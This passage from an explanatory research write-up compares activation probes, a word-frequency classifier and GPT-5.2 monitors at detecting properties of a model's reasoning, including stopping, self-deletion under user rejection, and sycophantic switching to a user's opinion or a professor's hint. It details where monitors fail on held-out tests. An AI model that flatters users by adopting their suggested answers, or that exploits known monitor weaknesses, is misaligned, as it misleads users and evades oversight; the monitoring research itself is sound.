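| Unusual length | Whether the reasoning is longer or shorter than the model's average for that prompt | 200 rollouts |
| Answer entropy | How undecided the model is partway through | The probabilities when researchers force an answer |
| Compression | Which sentences to keep so that the model's predictions change least | The change in the forced answer and in the next sentence |

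In the self-deletion task, the prompt gives Gemma a command to shut itself down if it gets frustrated. The user then rejects answer after answer. Gemma's replies become increasingly self-critical, and it often ends up using the command.

For answer entropy, the researchers interrupt the reasoning after a sentence, add "So, the answer is:" and read the probabilities $p_i$ of the options. They summarise the spread as

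$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

With four options, an even split has an entropy of 1.39 nats, and a 97% preference for one option with 1% for each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. Calculating this requires no repeated sampling, because the model outputs the whole distribution at once.

The two tasks about influence rely on a switch rate, which is how much more often the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present. The label therefore depends partly on the question, not just on the single rollout that a method is given. Suppose the model gives the suggested answer in 14% of rollouts without the user's opinion and 50% with it. The switch rate is 36 percentage points, enough for the benchmark to label the rollouts that give the suggested answer as sycophantic. But about 14 of every 50 such rollouts would probably have given that answer without the user's opinion. Ivanova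 and colleagues adjust the score for this, but no adjustment can identify which rollouts those are.

### Methods, held-out tests and score

The researchers compared eight methods on the seven tasks with two possible answers:

- Three probes read activations. A linear probe uses the last token, an attention probe learns which tokens to weight across the text, and an SAE probe uses features from a sparse autoencoder.
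- TF-IDF, a classifier based on word frequencies, uses only the text and gives more weight to distinctive words.
- Four monitors use GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, to read the reasoning. They either see a few labelled examples or none, and give either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 100.

The comparison doesn't include lenses or free-text readers. A later version of the work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, adds human reviewers, monitors with optimised prompts and a language-model agent with interpretability tools.

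Each of the seven tasks has a test on familiar material and a held-out test meant to catch methods that have learned the quirks of one dataset. The held-out test usually uses different material. For example, methods trained to detect agreement with a user's opinion on moral dilemmas must detect it in judgements about sarcasm. For stopping and self-deletion, the test set stays the same, and the researchers instead change the training data from maths puzzles to a mixture of other subjects.

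The score is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

A method that gets 90% of each class right scores 0.81. Tossing a fair coin scores $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, which is the chance level. Always answering "yes" scores 0, so a biased method can fall below chance even if it has some useful information. The researchers therefore also report AUC.

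### No method wins everywhere

| Task | Result on the held-out test |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Every probe has an AUC above 0.90, and the monitors score below chance |
| Self-deletion | Linear and SAE probes score highest |
| Follow-up question | All methods are near chance or below it |
| User's opinion | Probes and monitors fall to about chance, and TF-IDF loses least |
| Professor's hint | The attention probe leads with 0.67, against 0.46 for the monitor without examples and 0.40 for TF-IDF |
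| Unusual answer | Most methods barely beat chance, and TF-IDF scores 0.241 |
| Unusual length | Monitors do best, with the attention probe about level |
| Answer entropy | Every method does worse than guessing the average |
| Compression (no separate held-out test) | No method does well |

Probes or TF-IDF beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks. The later version, which tested more methods, also found no overall winner, as trained classifiers, the agent and the monitors each did best on different tasks. Combining the methods, with the choices made on familiar material, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks, a modest achievement because the reviewers often did no better than chance.

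Testing only on familiar material would have made the methods look much better. When the test used the same kind of moral dilemmas as the training data, the linear probe scored 0.81 on the user's opinion, and a monitor given examples scored 0.83. On the professor's hint, two monitors scored 0.77, higher than every probe, but the one without examples dropped to 0.46 on questions about everyday physical tasks.

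The monitors did badly on stopping partly because they predicted it too often. With training material from other subjects, the monitors that gave scores predicted that the model was about to stop in 93% of cases, although the true rate was 50%. At that rate, the highest possible g-mean² is 0.14, even if every "no" is correct. With thresholds set on maths puzzles, their AUC was 0.60 to 0.62, which is slightly better than chance but far below the probes' AUC of more than 0.90. On self-deletion, by contrast, the probes and these monitors had similar AUCs. The probes' higher g-mean² came from better thresholds, not from information that only the activations contained.

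A similar problem affects answer entropy. On familiar questions, the attention probe explained 42% of the variance, compared with 25% for the best monitor. Average entropy ranged from 0.03 to 0.45 across the held-out datasets, so a method trained on one range could rank the prefixes correctly and still predict the wrong values. Scoring the rankings would show whether the methods failed to order the prefixes by entropy or only predicted values on the wrong scale.

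The probes' successes don't show that activations reveal more than text does, because the probes and TF-IDF trained on far more examples than the monitors saw. For stopping, each training set had 46,160 examples. Ivanova and colleagues make this point and don't claim that probes are better monitors. TF-IDF also reads only text, so when the group that includes it beats the monitors, activations may not be the reason. A fairer control would train a language model on the same texts and labels, as Du and colleagues did for their own task.

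Activations have their clearest lead over both kinds of text reader on the professor's hint, but that held-out test has only 20 questions. Its 1,196 rollouts are not independent, because rollouts from the same question share most of what makes it easy or hard. The stopping test is also small, with 58 prefixes.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) similarly compares a probe applied just before the final answer with a monitor that reads the whole reasoning. The monitor is GPT-5-nano, a small model, and a probe that beats a weak monitor might not beat a strong one. The choice of black-box baseline therefore matters as much here as it does for planted rules.

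### Shortcuts in the text

Length is the most obvious shortcut. Prefixes that are about to end tend to be longer, so the researchers balanced the two classes within each band of 500 tokens. They also balanced the classes within each prompt, because some prompts lead to early stopping more often than others. Every candidate prefix ends just before the model states an answer, so the negative cases also look as if they are about to end. For self-deletion, the researchers matched conversations by the number of turns and the length of the last reply.

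Whether an answer is correct can also reveal its label. In early versions of the professor task, the hint sometimes pointed to a wrong answer, and monitors reached an AUC above 0.96. They could often succeed by solving the question themselves and checking whether the model got it wrong. Ivanova and colleagues then made the hint always correct, so that following it and reasoning independently would lead to the same answer. But they also describe the familiar test set as moral dilemmas, which have no agreed correct answer, so it isn't clear how far this control applies there.

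A method might still score well on the user's-opinion task by detecting uncertainty instead of sycophancy, because a model that is unsure is easier to sway. A baseline that used only the entropy of forced answers reached an AUC of 0.83 on the held-out test, about as good as the best methods. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method has found sycophancy.

### From behaviour to activations

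A label from repeated sampling describes how a model behaves from a given prefix under given sampling settings, for example that it stops soon or answers "B" in about 92% of rollouts. Anyone can check this by running the model again. But the label doesn't establish that the activations at the end of the prefix contain "B" or a plan to stop.

Suppose a model has just started to multiply 4,817 by 362 in writing, and all 50 rollouts from that point end with the right product, 1,743,754. The model may simply be reliable at long multiplication, and reach the number only through the lines it has yet to write. A lens that doesn't show the product at this point could therefore be correct, even though the activations already determine the outcome in the sense that the rest of the computation starts from them.

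Forcing an answer helps distinguish the two possibilities. If the model gives the right product when researchers interrupt it, the answer was available without further writing. If the forced answers vary but the full rollouts agree, the later writing produced the agreement. The interruption is itself a new question, though, so it can affect the answer. Across five wordings of the interruption, the entropy scores had an average rank correlation of 0.62, so the wording makes some difference.

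Labels based on advantage can also be wrong in the reverse direction, marking a step as unimportant when the model needs its result. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression so reliably that it gets the right answer from any point in its reasoning. Each step then has an advantage of zero, although the model may need the result of every one. A tool that reports such a result is correct, but its output won't match the labels.

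A high-scoring probe for stopping may only be detecting repeated checking, which tends to come before the end of the reasoning. Researchers could test this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and sampling another 50 rollouts. If the number that stop soon fell from 46 to 27, and a random shift of the same size had no such effect, that would be evidence that the direction influences the decision to stop.
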